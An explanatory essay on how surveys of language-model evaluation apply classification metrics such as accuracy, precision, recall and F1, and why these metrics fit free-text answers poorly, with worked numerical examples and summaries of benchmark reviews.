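# How surveys of language model evaluation use classification metrics, and where those metrics fail for generated text

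## What classification metrics measure and why generated text does not fit them directly

A language model is a computer program that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. It starts with the user's text, assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, picks one by some rule, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. People use language models to answer questions, summarise documents, write code and get advice, and anyone who builds or buys one wants to know how well it does these tasks.

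Researchers usually evaluate language models with a benchmark, a fixed set of test items that every model under comparison answers. Most benchmarks include a reference answer for each item, which is a text or label that the benchmark's makers treat as correct. A metric then reduces all of a model's answers to a single number. Several of the most common metrics, including accuracy, precision, recall and F1, are much older than language models. These are classification metrics, which researchers compute by counting correct and incorrect labels, and they suit systems that output only a label.

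A classifier can only output a class from a fixed list. A spam filter, for example, labels each email either "spam" or "not spam". *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) describes the general case as a function that maps each item to one of n classes. A language model asked why a loaf of bread turned out dense can return any of an unlimited number of texts. Many of them are helpful, some are wrong, and some are right about the yeast but wrong about the oven. To report an accuracy for those answers, someone must first assign each text a label, and most of the difficulty lies in that step.

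### Counting right and wrong labels

Binary classification uses two labels, "positive" and "negative". Positive is the class somebody is looking for. Chicco and Jurman (2020) note in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC)* that in medicine it usually refers to the sick patients. Each item has a true label and a label assigned by the system, so there are four possible combinations.

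| | System answers "positive" | System answers "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| Item is positive | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN) |
| Item is negative | False positive (FP) | True negative (TN) |

The second word of each name is the system's answer, and the first word shows whether that answer is right. In *Unveiling LLM Evaluation Focused on Metrics*, a survey of metrics for language models, Hu and Zhou (2024) interpret each standard formula as a probability. (Their version of the table above misprints the false-positive cell as "FN".) Let X be the system's label for an item and Y the true label, with 1 for positive and 0 for negative.

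| Metric | Formula | As a probability |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN) | P(X = Y) |
| Recall, or sensitivity | TP / (TP + FN) | P(X = 1, given Y = 1) |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | P(Y = 1, given X = 1) |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | P(X = 0, given Y = 0) |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | Harmonic mean of the probabilities for precision and recall |
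| Macro-F1 | Sum of the F1 scores of all labels / number of labels | Average of those harmonic means, one per label |
| Micro-F1 | F1 from counts pooled over all labels | P(X = Y) |

Hu and Zhou give no formula for specificity, so the one here is from Chicco and Jurman. Specificity is recall with the positive and negative labels swapped.

Recall is the proportion of truly positive items that a system flags, such as the share of people with a disease whom a test catches. Precision is the proportion of flagged items that are truly positive, such as the share of people flagged by the test who have the disease. Raising one usually lowers the other, since a system that flags more items catches more of the positives but also raises more false alarms. Many classifiers give each item a score and flag everything above a threshold, so moving the threshold changes the trade-off. Hu and Zhou point out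 that the curves showing this trade-off at every threshold need such a score, which a language model may not supply.

The probabilities in the table describe a population, and a benchmark is only a sample from it. Hu and Zhou remark that researchers often skip this point. They usually assume that the test items are drawn at random from all the text the model might face, which seems optimistic for a set of exam questions.

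F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. A system with precision 1.00 and recall 0.10 has an ordinary average of 0.55 but an F1 of 0.18. Christen, Hand and Kirielle (2023), in *A Review of the F-Measure*, trace the measure to Van Rijsbergen's 1979 book on information retrieval, the study of search engines. In retrieval, the positives are the documents relevant to a query. People searching a library don't care how many irrelevant documents the engine correctly left out, and neither precision nor recall counts these true negatives. *Evaluation Evaluation a Monte Carlo study* (2015) adds that retrieval researchers tend to assume nobody can know the relevance of documents the engine did not return. According to Christen and colleagues, the measure spread from retrieval to information extraction in 1992 and then to classification generally, mostly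 without any argument that it was suitable. They consider it inappropriate wherever both classes matter.

With more than two labels, evaluators usually compute a separate F1 for each label, treating that label as positive and all others as negative. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of these scores, so a label with 20 items counts as much as a label with 50. For micro-F1, they add up the true positives, false positives and false negatives over all labels, then compute precision, recall and F1 once from the totals.

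When every item has exactly one true label and receives exactly one answer, micro-F1 equals accuracy, so reporting both adds no information. If a system labels a B item as A, that is a false positive for A and a false negative for B. Each error therefore adds one to both totals, while each correct answer adds one true positive. If C of N answers are correct, micro-precision and micro-recall both equal C / (C + (N − C)), or C / N, and so does their harmonic mean, micro-F1. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives an example with classes of 50, 30 and 20 items, of which a classifier gets 45, 25 and 10 right. Accuracy and micro-F1 are both 0.80. Macro-F1 is 0.757, because the classifier missed half of the smallest class and its F1 there is only 0.625.

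Opitz found two formulas in use under the name macro-F1: the average of the class F1 scores, as above, and the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall. The two can differ by as much as 0.5 on the same predictions, so macro-F1 scores are hard to compare unless their formulas are reported.

### A system that always gives the same answer

If 90 of 100 items are positive and a system labels all 100 positive, it has 90 true positives, 10 false positives, and no true or false negatives.

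| Metric | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90 / 100 | 0.90 |
| Precision | 90 / 100 | 0.90 |
| Recall | 90 / 90 | 1.00 |
| F1 | 2 × 0.90 × 1.00 / 1.90 | 0.95 |
| Specificity | 0 / 10 | 0 |
| Macro-F1 | (0.947 + 0) / 2 | 0.47 |

The zero in the last row is the F1 for the negative label, which the system never uses. Hu and Zhou warn that a system like this has high recall, precision and F1, even though nobody should prefer it. Only its low specificity and macro-F1 reveal the problem.

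Renaming the classes so that the 10 rare items are the positive ones lowers F1 from 0.95 to 0, although the system and the data stay the same. Hicks, Strümke and colleagues (2022) point out this asymmetry in *On evaluation metrics for medical applications of artificial intelligence*. Accuracy stays at 0.90 under either naming, but it depends on the mix of classes because it is an average of recall and specificity weighted by class share, here 0.9 × 1.00 + 0.1 × 0. On a set with 50 positives and 50 negatives, the same system would score 0.50. Opitz therefore treats accuracy as a sound estimate of how often a system is right on one particular collection, but a weak guide to collections with a different mix.

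A large number of easy negatives can also make a system look better than it is. Hicks and colleagues recalculated the results of a published bowel polyp detector whose developers had reported one main figure, a sensitivity of 99.7 per cent (337 of 338 polyps found). Counting by video frame, Hicks and colleagues calculated an accuracy of 0.99, a specificity of 0.99 and a precision of 0.33, meaning that two out of three flagged frames showed no polyp. The 169,000 false alarms barely lower the accuracy because the count includes more than 16 million polyp-free frames.

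As a remedy, Hu and Zhou recommend reporting sensitivity and specificity together with precision, recall and F1. Chicco and Jurman prefer the Matthews correlation coefficient, which uses all four cells of the table and is 0 for a system that always gives the majority answer. Both remedies require a count of true negatives.

### What the formulas take for granted

These scores measure what their formulas suggest only if four conditions hold. One is that the system and the benchmark share a fixed list of labels. If a language model is asked to sort reviews into "positive" and "negative" and writes "mixed", the table has no cell for that answer. The evaluator must count it as an error, discard it, or assign it to the nearest label, and the score depends on that choice.

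Each item also needs exactly one true label. Hu and Zhou say that classification metrics work poorly for ambiguous items and items with several correct labels, and real documents contain many of these. *Word-level Annotation of GDPR Transparency Compliance in Privacy Policies* (2025), which uses language models to mark the disclosures that European data-protection law requires, gives the example of "promoting our business through marketing", a phrase that may count both as a purpose of data processing and as a legitimate interest. A system that finds only one of these labels misses a correct label without adding a false one, so micro-F1 no longer necessarily equals accuracy.

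The reference labels must be reliable. If 5 of 100 labels are wrong, a system that is right about every item scores 0.95, while one that reproduces the mistakes scores 1.00. Hu and Zhou call this the problem of the imperfect gold standard. Statisticians have developed methods to correct for it, mostly for medical diagnostic tests, but Hu and Zhou find that research on language models rarely uses them.

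Finally, the system has to answer every item. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions, gets 72 right and leaves 20 blank. Its accuracy is 0.90 over the questions it answered and 0.72 over all of them. Its micro-F1 is 0.80, because the 8 wrong answers count as both false positives and false negatives, but the blanks count only as false negatives, which gives a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.72.

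A language model that sorts reviews or flags spam can meet these conditions well enough for the metrics to work as they do for any other classifier. The conditions no longer hold when the answer is the text the model generates.

### Belonging to the set of correct answers

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes grading generated text in terms of sets. Given a question Q, the model returns a response R, which can be any member of S, the set of all finite-length texts. The correct answers to Q form a subset of S called A_Q. Evaluation means deciding whether R belongs to A_Q.

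This is, in a way, classification with two labels, "correct" and "incorrect". But while a spam filter chooses its own label, a language model produces text, and a grader (a person, program or other model that turns the output into a score) assigns the label. The grader rarely has the set A_Q as a list to check against. How much that matters depends on what the set looks like.

Sometimes a question has only one correct answer. Chandak and colleagues mention SQuAD, an older reading-comprehension benchmark, where a program could grade a response by string comparison with the reference answer. This method requires no understanding of the question, and two people who run the program will get the same score.

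More often, a question has one answer that can be worded in many ways. "Ottawa", "It's Ottawa" and "The capital of Canada is Ottawa" all convey the same fact, and one half can be written in infinitely many ways, including 1/2, 0.5 and 3/6. A program can often use rules to test whether two mathematical expressions are equal, but Chandak and colleagues see no efficient way to list every paraphrase of an answer in ordinary language. A grader that compares strings will therefore reject correct answers that are worded differently from the reference answer.

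A question can also have several substantively different correct answers. Chandak and colleagues give the example of asking for a graph (a network of points and connecting lines) that contains a cycle, which many different graphs would satisfy. Comparing responses with one reference graph would mark most correct ones wrong, though it is easy to check directly whether a graph contains a cycle. Two good computer programs or mathematical proofs may also have little in common, so a grader does better to run the program or check the proof than to compare it with a reference. Such questions are not rare, and many others do not make clear what sort of answer is wanted. When Chandak and colleagues reused existing multiple-choice exams without the options, they had to drop more than half of the questions, many of which relied on the options to show what sort of answer the examiner wanted. They restrict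 their findings to questions with a unique answer.

For some requests, no fact determines whether a response is correct. Chandak and colleagues state that the definition of A_Q assumes one can determine whether a response is true. A request for a wedding poem does not meet this assumption, because two competent readers may disagree about the poem without either being mistaken, and further research would not settle the disagreement. Advice on whether to accept a job may contain a false statement about tax, but the recommendation itself is neither true nor false. A summary that reverses a paper's finding is wrong, but two faithful summaries can differ without either being the correct one. A grader can still mark responses to such requests "correct" or "incorrect", and software can compute an accuracy from those marks, but it is much less clear what that accuracy estimates.

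### The missing true negatives

Even when a free-text answer is clearly right or wrong, it does not fill all four cells of the two-by-two table. If a model is asked for the capital of Canada and writes "Ottawa", that can count as a true positive. A true negative would be any wrong text the model did not write, such as "Toronto", and there are infinitely many of those. Counting them pushes every system's accuracy to 1, however poor its answers, while leaving them out makes specificity zero or undefined for every system.

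A milder form of the problem appears when models mark phrases in a document. *Word-level Annotation of GDPR Transparency Compliance in Privacy Policies* evaluates its models on both labels and phrases. For labels, each passage gets a yes-or-no entry for each of 21 legal requirements, so correct "no" entries can be counted as true negatives. For phrases, the candidates are all the stretches of text a model could mark, and a 100-word passage contains 5,050 continuous stretches. Suppose three of them should be marked, and a model marks two of the three plus one wrong stretch. Accuracy over all candidates would be 5,048 / 5,050, or 0.9996. Precision, recall and F1 would each be 0.67, which describes the model's performance far better.

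Studies of programs that tag medical notes with standard terms report recall and precision far more often than accuracy or specificity. In the systematic review *Natural language processing algorithms for mapping clinical text fragments onto ontology concepts*, 88 per cent of the studies reported recall and 86 per cent reported precision, while only 14 per cent reported accuracy and 7.8 per cent reported specificity.

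Precision and recall do not need true negatives, which probably helps explain why they also appear in metrics for generated text. *XQDT* (2026) presents one such metric for texts that a model writes from a set of data. It sorts units of information into correct, incorrect, extra and omitted. Precision is the number of correct units divided by all units in the text, and recall is the same number divided by all units in the data. If a record has five facts, and a text gets three right and one wrong, omits one and adds two, its precision is 3/6 and its recall is 3/5.

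Recall can be calculated here because the input data effectively list everything the text should contain. The question about dense bread has no such list. If there were ten good explanations and the model gave one, its recall would be only 0.1 even if the answer was helpful, and nobody knows how many good explanations there actually are. So false negatives can be as hard to count as true negatives, and recall, unlike precision, requires a count of false negatives.

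The reported accuracy of free-text answers is usually just the share of responses that a grader marked correct, which is simpler than the formula in the table. This can be described in the table's terms by counting each rejected response as both a false positive and a false negative, but precision, recall and F1 then all equal that same share, for the same reason that micro-F1 equals accuracy. Hu and Zhou use "accuracy" in both ways. Their formulas define it as P(X = Y), while an earlier list of criteria defines it as how well a model produces the desired results, judged against reference answers or by specialists.

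The grader, on the other hand, is a classifier in the full sense. It receives a response, returns "correct" or "incorrect", and can err in both directions, so for the grader true negatives do exist: they are the bad answers that it rejects. Where correctness is a matter of fact, this gives a simple relation. If a is the share of responses that really are correct, the share that the grader marks correct is

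a × (grader's recall) + (1 − a) × (1 − grader's specificity).

Suppose 60 per cent of a model's responses are correct. A lenient grader with recall 0.95 and specificity 0.80 would mark 65 per cent as correct, made up of 57 per cent that are correct and 8 per cent that are not. A strict grader with recall 0.80 and specificity 0.95 would mark 50 per cent as correct, made up of 48 per cent and 2 per cent. Each result would be reported as the model's accuracy, even though both graders scored the same responses.

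## How surveys organise the field and how much of it is scored right or wrong

A survey paper collects and sorts other people's research on a subject. Several surveys of language model evaluation report how often researchers score answers as right or wrong. A survey's headings also show which choices in an evaluation its writers consider important. Some surveys sort evaluations by subject, some by formula and some by the steps of the procedure, and few discuss early on whether the questions have correct answers at all.

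### Subjects, formulas and procedures

*A Survey on Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Chang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) divides the field into what, where and how to evaluate. "What" covers tasks, from sentiment analysis to medicine. "Where" covers datasets and benchmarks, of which the survey lists 46. "How" has only two branches, automatic evaluation for when a computer can calculate the score and human evaluation for when it can't.

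This works well for finding a test of contract review or Chinese medicine, but is less helpful for understanding what a score means. In the list of 46 benchmarks, the column for evaluation criteria gives "multitask accuracy" for MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, but "mathematical ability" for MATH and "code generation ability" for APPS, so a reader can't tell how answers to those two are marked right or wrong. Chang and colleagues also, oddly, classify Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on chatbots' answers, as automatic rather than human evaluation, presumably because software turns the votes into a ranking. This puts it in the same category as MMLU, though only MMLU has an answer key.

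Hu and Zhou sort metrics, rather than benchmarks, into three types: multiple-classification metrics (accuracy, precision, recall and F1), token-similarity metrics (which compare an output with a reference text) and question-answering metrics. The question-answering metrics cover only the case in which the answer is a stretch of a passage supplied with the question, not free answers. The model ranks candidate stretches by probability. Strict accuracy is the share of questions for which the top candidate is the reference answer, and lenient accuracy is the share for which the reference answer is among the top five. Mean reciprocal rank is the average, across questions, of 1 divided by the reference answer's rank. If the reference answers to three questions rank 1st, 3rd and 10th, strict accuracy is 1/3, lenient accuracy is 2/3 and mean reciprocal rank is (1 + 1/3 + 1/10) / 3, or 0.48.

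All three of these scores compare the output with one listed answer. Hu and Zhou describe ROUGE, the most common token-similarity metric, as F1 calculated over words or short word sequences. So the three types are more alike than their names suggest, and none involves a person or model reading the answer and judging it.

*A Systematic Survey and Critical Review on Evaluating Large Language Models* (Laskar, Alqahtani and colleagues, 2024) follows the steps of an evaluation in order. It starts with setup, where researchers choose the benchmark and model. It then covers response generation, where they write a prompt and set the decoding parameters that control how the model picks tokens. It ends with evaluation methodology, where a script often has to extract the answer from a longer text before a metric, a person or another model can score it.

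This scheme includes choices that readers can't infer from a benchmark's name. For example, two teams tested the effect of limiting summary length in the prompt on SAMSum, a dataset of chat conversations. One found that scores fell, and the other found that they rose. Laskar and colleagues suspect that undisclosed decoding settings may explain such contradictions. But scoring comes near the end of the workflow, after the questions are chosen, and that choice largely determines whether exact match can work. Laskar and colleagues warn that string matching may be unreliable for generative tasks, but they list this as one of many problems, alongside faulty labels and test questions that leak into training data.

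### Capabilities in place of tasks

Older evaluations tested one task at a time, such as translation or text classification. Cao, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Generalizable Evaluation in the LLM Era*, describe a move from testing tasks to testing capabilities. A language model handles all the old tasks by generating text, so they are less distinct from one another and any prompt can count as a separate task. Cao and colleagues therefore group benchmarks under knowledge, reasoning, instruction following, multimodal understanding (of images as well as text, for instance) and safety. They put all the conventional language tasks under instruction following.

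They also describe a move from manual to automated methods of writing tests and judging answers. One reason is that models improve faster than people can write new tests. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of primary-school mathematics problems, rose from 74 to 95 per cent within two years. Their main worry is that test sets are finite, while models' abilities seem to grow without limit.

The name of a capability describes what a test is for but not the form of the answer. A test of "reasoning" may require a letter, a number or a five-page proof, which need very different scoring. Cao and colleagues note that mathematics is among the most closely examined areas of reasoning and that its precise structure makes assessment straightforward. Ease of scoring may therefore influence which capabilities researchers study.

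*From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (Fang, Wo and colleagues, 2026) takes the capability approach much further, with 14 domains and 91 subskills drawn from human cognitive science. Several language models assigned 15,934 papers from 2023 to 2025 to these domains. Language and meaning received 22.3 per cent of the papers and reasoning 21.3 per cent, while six domains received less than 2 per cent each. The classification is good at showing which subjects are neglected, but it doesn't show how the papers test them, such as whether those on reasoning use multiple-choice questions.

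Some of these schemes reflect how answers are scored, even though scoring isn't one of their categories. In *Beyond Benchmark*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025) borrow from human psychology to sort more than 200 benchmarks and evaluation frameworks into general intelligence (IQ), professional expertise (PQ) and alignment with human values (EQ). They say IQ and PQ have many established benchmarks, but EQ has "no strict benchmarks", only tools such as MT-Bench, in which a language model grades conversations. They don't define "strict", but nearly all their examples for IQ and PQ, including MMLU and the programming test HumanEval, have an answer key or a program that checks the answer. This suggests that "strict" partly means having an agreed way to mark answers.

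*A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (Ni, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts 283 benchmarks into general capabilities, specific domains such as law or chemistry, and specific targets such as safety or the ability to act as an agent. These groups are also based on subject matter, but the survey records the data type and scores used for each benchmark. Its table of language benchmarks has 14 entries, nine of which list accuracy or exact match among their scores. The other five are BERTScore, BARTScore, MT-Bench, MDIA and BiGGenBench, and they are the only entries whose data type is "generation". (BERTScore and BARTScore are really metrics, not benchmarks.) Fourteen entries are too few to show whether this pattern holds for all 283 benchmarks.

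The same table shows reforms to benchmarks. HellaSwag and WinoGrande, both from 2019, made it harder for models to guess answers from superficial cues in the wording. Xtreme extended testing to 40 languages in 2020. All three kept accuracy as a score, so these reforms changed the questions much more than the scoring.

Some general overviews from 2026 cover scoring at greater length. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight dimensions, including capability, fairness and human oversight. It separately distinguishes four ways to score an output: comparing it with a reference, calculating a score from the model's own probabilities, asking another model to judge it, or running it if it is a computer program. *From Performance to Purpose* (2026) has four domains (performance, interaction, operations and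 governance) and treats F1 and the word-overlap metric BLEU as traditional performance scores. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) separates capability benchmarks from clinical application, and covers the accuracy of free-text outputs under clinical application. This division roughly matches whether a task has an answer key.

Other surveys take the scoring as given. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 papers on benchmark compression, which estimates a model's full score from part of the test. It cites evidence that less than 20 per cent of the items in some popular benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, can give nearly the same results as the whole. Compression succeeds when the short test reproduces the full test's score or ranking, so if the full test marks good answers wrong, a successful short version will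 too.

### The separate literature on generated text

Researchers who build systems for translation, summarisation and dialogue have their own surveys, organised around a different problem. *A Survey of Automatic Evaluation Methods on Text, Visual and Speech Generations* (2025) sorts methods for text into five classes:

- heuristic methods, such as counting shared words
- embedding-based methods, which compare numerical representations of meaning
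- learning-based methods, which train a network on human ratings
- methods that prompt a language model to evaluate the text
- benchmarks for specific capabilities, such as mathematics.

Benchmarks are the whole subject of Ni and colleagues' survey, but here they are only one class of five.

The two literatures also test different things. People who run benchmarks test a model against an answer key they treat as correct, while researchers who study generated text often test the metric itself, usually by comparing its scores with human ratings. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), for example, reviews how researchers validated such metrics and how well the scores correlate with human judgements.

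The largest count comes from *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026), where NLG stands for natural language generation. They used language models to extract information from 14,171 conference papers published between 2020 and 2025, and analysed 3,334 papers on open-ended text. About 95 per cent used automatic metrics. The share using a judge, a language model that grades the output, rose from under 1 per cent before 2023 to 46 per cent in 2025, while the share using human evaluation fell from 51 to 43 per cent. Older metrics remain common in this sample too, with 81.5 per cent of the machine translation papers reporting BLEU.

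Yang and colleagues left out classification tasks and outputs that a program can verify exactly, so their percentages don't show how often the field as a whole uses accuracy. The exclusion was hard to apply. Two people who read the same 110 papers agreed on whether a paper dealt with text generation for only 82 per cent of them. Most of the disagreements involved classification tasks or outputs that weren't in ordinary language.

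No single metric dominates this literature the way accuracy dominates benchmarks. According to *AutoMetrics* (2025), a review by Schmidtova and colleagues found 283 different automatic metrics in 110 papers from 2023. A researcher comparing a new summariser with five older ones may find that no two papers used the same set of metrics.

The two groups also focus on different parts of an evaluation. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) reviews 257 papers on evaluation methods from 1981 to 2024. Of those in the main archive for language research, 46.9 per cent dealt with metrics and 25.0 per cent with data. Of those in broader machine learning venues, 18.5 per cent dealt with metrics and 44.6 per cent with data. This may be one reason general surveys of language models discuss test sets at length and often treat the metric as a detail.

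### What surveys file under "accuracy"

The conventions of classification are easiest to see in Chang and colleagues' list of automatic metrics. The last column of this table shows what an evaluator needs to calculate each group of metrics.

| Heading | Metrics listed | What they require |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Exact match, quasi-exact match, F1, ROUGE | A reference label or text |
| Calibration | Expected calibration error, area under the curve of selective accuracy and coverage | A right-or-wrong verdict and a confidence level for each answer |
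| Fairness | Demographic parity difference, equalized odds difference | A yes-or-no prediction for each case |
| Robustness | Attack success rate, performance drop rate | A right-or-wrong verdict for the former, any score for the latter |

Chang and colleagues group exact match, F1 and ROUGE under "accuracy", though the three measure different things. Exact match tests whether two texts are identical, F1 combines precision and recall, and ROUGE measures how much wording two texts share. A summary with a ROUGE score of 0.40 may be entirely faithful to the original but worded differently from the reference summary, so the score does not mean that 40 per cent of it is correct. Chang and colleagues say that the meaning of accuracy depends on the task. They also list accuracy among their six criteria for human evaluation, where it means agreement with the facts. The same summary could therefore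 have low accuracy when measured by ROUGE and high accuracy when judged by people.

Raza and colleagues define accuracy as closeness to a true value, or to one that people accept as true. This definition is clear enough for a date or a sum, but a wedding poem has no true or accepted value to compare it with.

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. To calculate expected calibration error, an evaluator groups the answers by confidence, compares average confidence with the share of correct answers in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. For example, a model might give 50 answers at 0.9 confidence, 40 of them correct, and 50 at 0.6 confidence, 30 of them correct. The gaps are 0.10 and 0, so the error is 0.05. If these are free-text answers and a more lenient grader accepts five more in the first group, that group's share of correct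 answers rises to 0.90 and the error falls to 0, even though the model's answers and confidence are the same.

The fairness metrics are even closer to classification. Demographic parity difference is one group's rate of positive predictions minus another's. If a model that screens job applications recommends 40 per cent of the men and 30 per cent of the women, the difference is 0.10. Equalized odds difference is the larger of two gaps between the groups, one in their true-positive rates and one in their false-positive rates. Neither formula applies directly to a model that writes reference letters, because a letter is not a yes-or-no prediction. Someone could first sort the letters into "strong" and "weak", but the result would depend partly on how they sorted them.

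Performance drop rate is more flexible because it works with any kind of score. It is the proportion of the score that a model loses when somebody tampers with the prompt. If ROUGE falls from 0.40 to 0.30, the drop rate is 0.25. So robustness measures don't have to be based on right-or-wrong verdicts, although many are.

Research on factual accuracy uses the same framing, which seems more natural there. *Hallucination to Truth* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2025) reviews 64 articles on fact-checking with language models, selected from 14,685 database records. It finds that evaluators most often treat the work as classification, deciding whether a claim is true or whether a response contains an error. They therefore use accuracy, precision, recall and F1, with macro-averaged versions when the labels are "supported", "refuted" and "inconclusive".

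This is reasonable for a fact-checking system whose whole output is one of those labels, but less so for evaluating a long answer. Rahman and colleagues object that a binary verdict hides poor reasoning and subtle inaccuracies. An answer with one wrong date and an answer that is false throughout can both count as "incorrect".

### Which models and tasks the counts describe

Hu and Zhou call classification metrics the most common of their three types, and illustrate their use with a table of 23 biomedical language models and the metrics reported for each. About half of these models, including BioBERT, SciBERT, PubMedBERT and ClinicalBERT, are encoders. An encoder turns text into numbers, and a small added component, trained on labelled examples, uses those numbers to predict a label. These encoders were built to label text rather than write answers, so accuracy and F1 suit them just as they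 suit a spam filter.

The benchmarks that Hu and Zhou found most often in this group support the same conclusion. BC5CDR and NCBI Disease test whether a system can find the names of diseases (and, in BC5CDR, chemicals), CHEMPROT tests whether it can identify how a chemical and a protein are related, and MedNLI tests whether it can tell if one clinical statement follows from another. A count dominated by such tasks will include many classification metrics, regardless of how people use chatbots.

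The choice of models is only part of the explanation. The table also includes models that write text, such as BioGPT, and Hu and Zhou see a trend towards redesigning question-answering benchmarks so that classification metrics apply. The evaluation of BioInstruct, for instance, includes question answering but uses only classification metrics and BERTScore. Hu and Zhou accept that redesigning benchmarks this way makes models easier to compare, but warn that it may neglect how fluent and comprehensible the text is.

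A similar caution applies to *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026), a review of 421 studies that apply language processing to students' evaluations of their teachers. Classification metrics appeared in 66.3 per cent of the studies and accuracy in 56.3 per cent. Accuracy was the only metric in 42 studies, and only eight reported human evaluation as a metric. As the title suggests, much of this work classifies comments by sentiment, for which F1 is a sensible choice. The figures would be more worrying if they described systems that write feedback to teachers. Measuring how much generated text is scored right or wrong requires a count that also records what form the answers take.

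### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) provide such a count in *Measuring what Matters*. They began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences in machine learning and language research, published between 2018 and 2024 (from 2020 for some conferences). They searched titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model", which left 2,189 articles. They then used GPT-4o mini, a small language model, to remove those that clearly did not qualify, which left 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read these and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an existing one.

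For each benchmark, the reviewers recorded the ability it is supposed to measure, the task and the metric. For GSM8K, for example, the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to solve school problems with short answers, and the metric is exact match.

| | Benchmarks using it at least partly | Benchmarks using nothing else |
|---|---|---|
| **Scoring** | | |
| Exact matching | 81.3% | 40.7% |
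| Matching with partial credit | 20.9% | 0.9% |
| Language model as judge | 17.1% | 3.1% |
| Human ratings | 13.0% | 1.8% |
| **Form of answer** | | |
| Free response | 46.4% | 17.8% |
| Multiple choice | 40.0% | 18.5% |
| Short free response | 38.5% | 13.2% |
| Other structured format | 21.1% | 8.6% |

"Exact matching" here probably also includes checking multiple-choice answers against the key, since the list of common metrics has no separate entry for multiple choice.

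The published percentages are compatible with very little misuse of exact matching on long free answers. Since 81.3 per cent of benchmarks use exact matching and 46.4 per cent use free responses, at least 27.7 per cent must use both, but these may apply exact matching to their multiple-choice parts and use a judge for their essays. The 17.8 per cent that use only free responses could all be among the 18.7 per cent that never use exact matching.

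They are also compatible with a different kind of reliance, in which benchmark makers mostly ask questions with short, fixed answers because those are easy to score. The marks would then be reliable but cover only a narrow range of work, whereas exact matching on free text marks some good answers wrong. Bean and colleagues found that fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, which at least fits a preference for short answers.

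The review has several limits. When a second reviewer independently coded 46 of the papers, agreement was moderate, averaging 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so small differences between the percentages mean little. Bean and colleagues point out that the review misses benchmarks that companies released without formal peer review. It also counts each benchmark once, regardless of how many people use it. The articles stop at 2024. Yang and colleagues found that judges spread quickly through research on text generation after that, and their share among new benchmarks has probably risen too.

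Only 16.0 per cent of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Hu and Zhou make a similar complaint about token-similarity metrics, and suggest that the complicated structure of text may have obscured the need for such methods. That explanation hardly applies to right-or-wrong scores. If a model gets 80 of 100 independent questions right, the standard error is the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 / 100, or 0.04, and the usual 95 per cent interval runs from about 72 to 88 per cent. Another model with 84 correct answers may be no better. The calculation takes a minute, so most benchmark papers more likely lack it because of habit than because it is difficult.

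### Why the reliance persists

The most obvious reason is that automatic evaluation takes less time and money than human judgement. Chang and colleagues say it saves time and reduces the influence of personal opinion, while Cao and colleagues describe human judgement of open-ended answers as expensive. Multiple choice can save even more. Raza and colleagues explain that an evaluator with access to a model's probabilities can compare those for each option, so the model need not write anything.

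*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that most benchmarks are public, so anyone can check a reported result, and that clear metrics help policymakers see what models can do and researchers see where gaps remain. It also observes that researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were capabilities. The clarity of the scores probably encourages this, since "92 per cent in mathematics" sounds like a measure of mathematical ability rather than of performance on one set of questions.

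*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) defends right-or-wrong scoring on other grounds. Pass-or-fail grading is coarse, but it forces graders to decide, and the paper reports that they agree more consistently than when they use finer scales. It is much more critical of ROUGE, which rewards similar wording, and of general "helpfulness" ratings, which graders often give without checking whether the answer is correct.

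This is a serious argument, because a score is of little use if graders can't agree on it. But part of the improvement comes from the scale itself. If one grader gives an answer 4 out of 5 and another gives it 5, they disagree. On a pass/fail scale they would both pass it, though their opinions would be no closer. Better agreement also doesn't show that graders are judging the right thing, since two people can agree perfectly on whether an essay has more than 500 words.

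Hu and Zhou think macro-F1 became popular partly because it lets researchers compare a new model with older ones. Researchers can keep using a faulty test for the same reason. Laskar and colleagues note that researchers continued to report results on HumanEval after others had found that it lacked essential test cases and had released a corrected version, HumanEvalPlus. A team that switches to the corrected version gets better measurements but can no longer compare its model with the old results.

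Laskar and colleagues cite an analysis of 212 papers by Balloccu and colleagues, who rated 79.3 per cent of the comparisons between models as unfair. Only 53.3 per cent of the papers shared their code, and 29.3 per cent gave the version of the model. Two accuracy figures look comparable because both are percentages, but the prompts, the subset of questions and the model versions may differ, so a fair comparison requires more than a shared metric.

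Nearly all the researchers whose surveys describe this reliance also criticise it. Ni and colleagues say that overreliance on accuracy and BLEU gives an incomplete picture of what models can do, and that benchmarks neglect whether the process behind an answer is credible. Raza and colleagues worry that strong results on capability tests can hide weak safety in a single total. They recommend reporting all eight dimensions separately, and fixing the weights in advance if a decision requires one number. Separate scores keep one dimension from hiding another, but they don't correct a bad score within a dimension, such as a capability rating based on poor exact matching.

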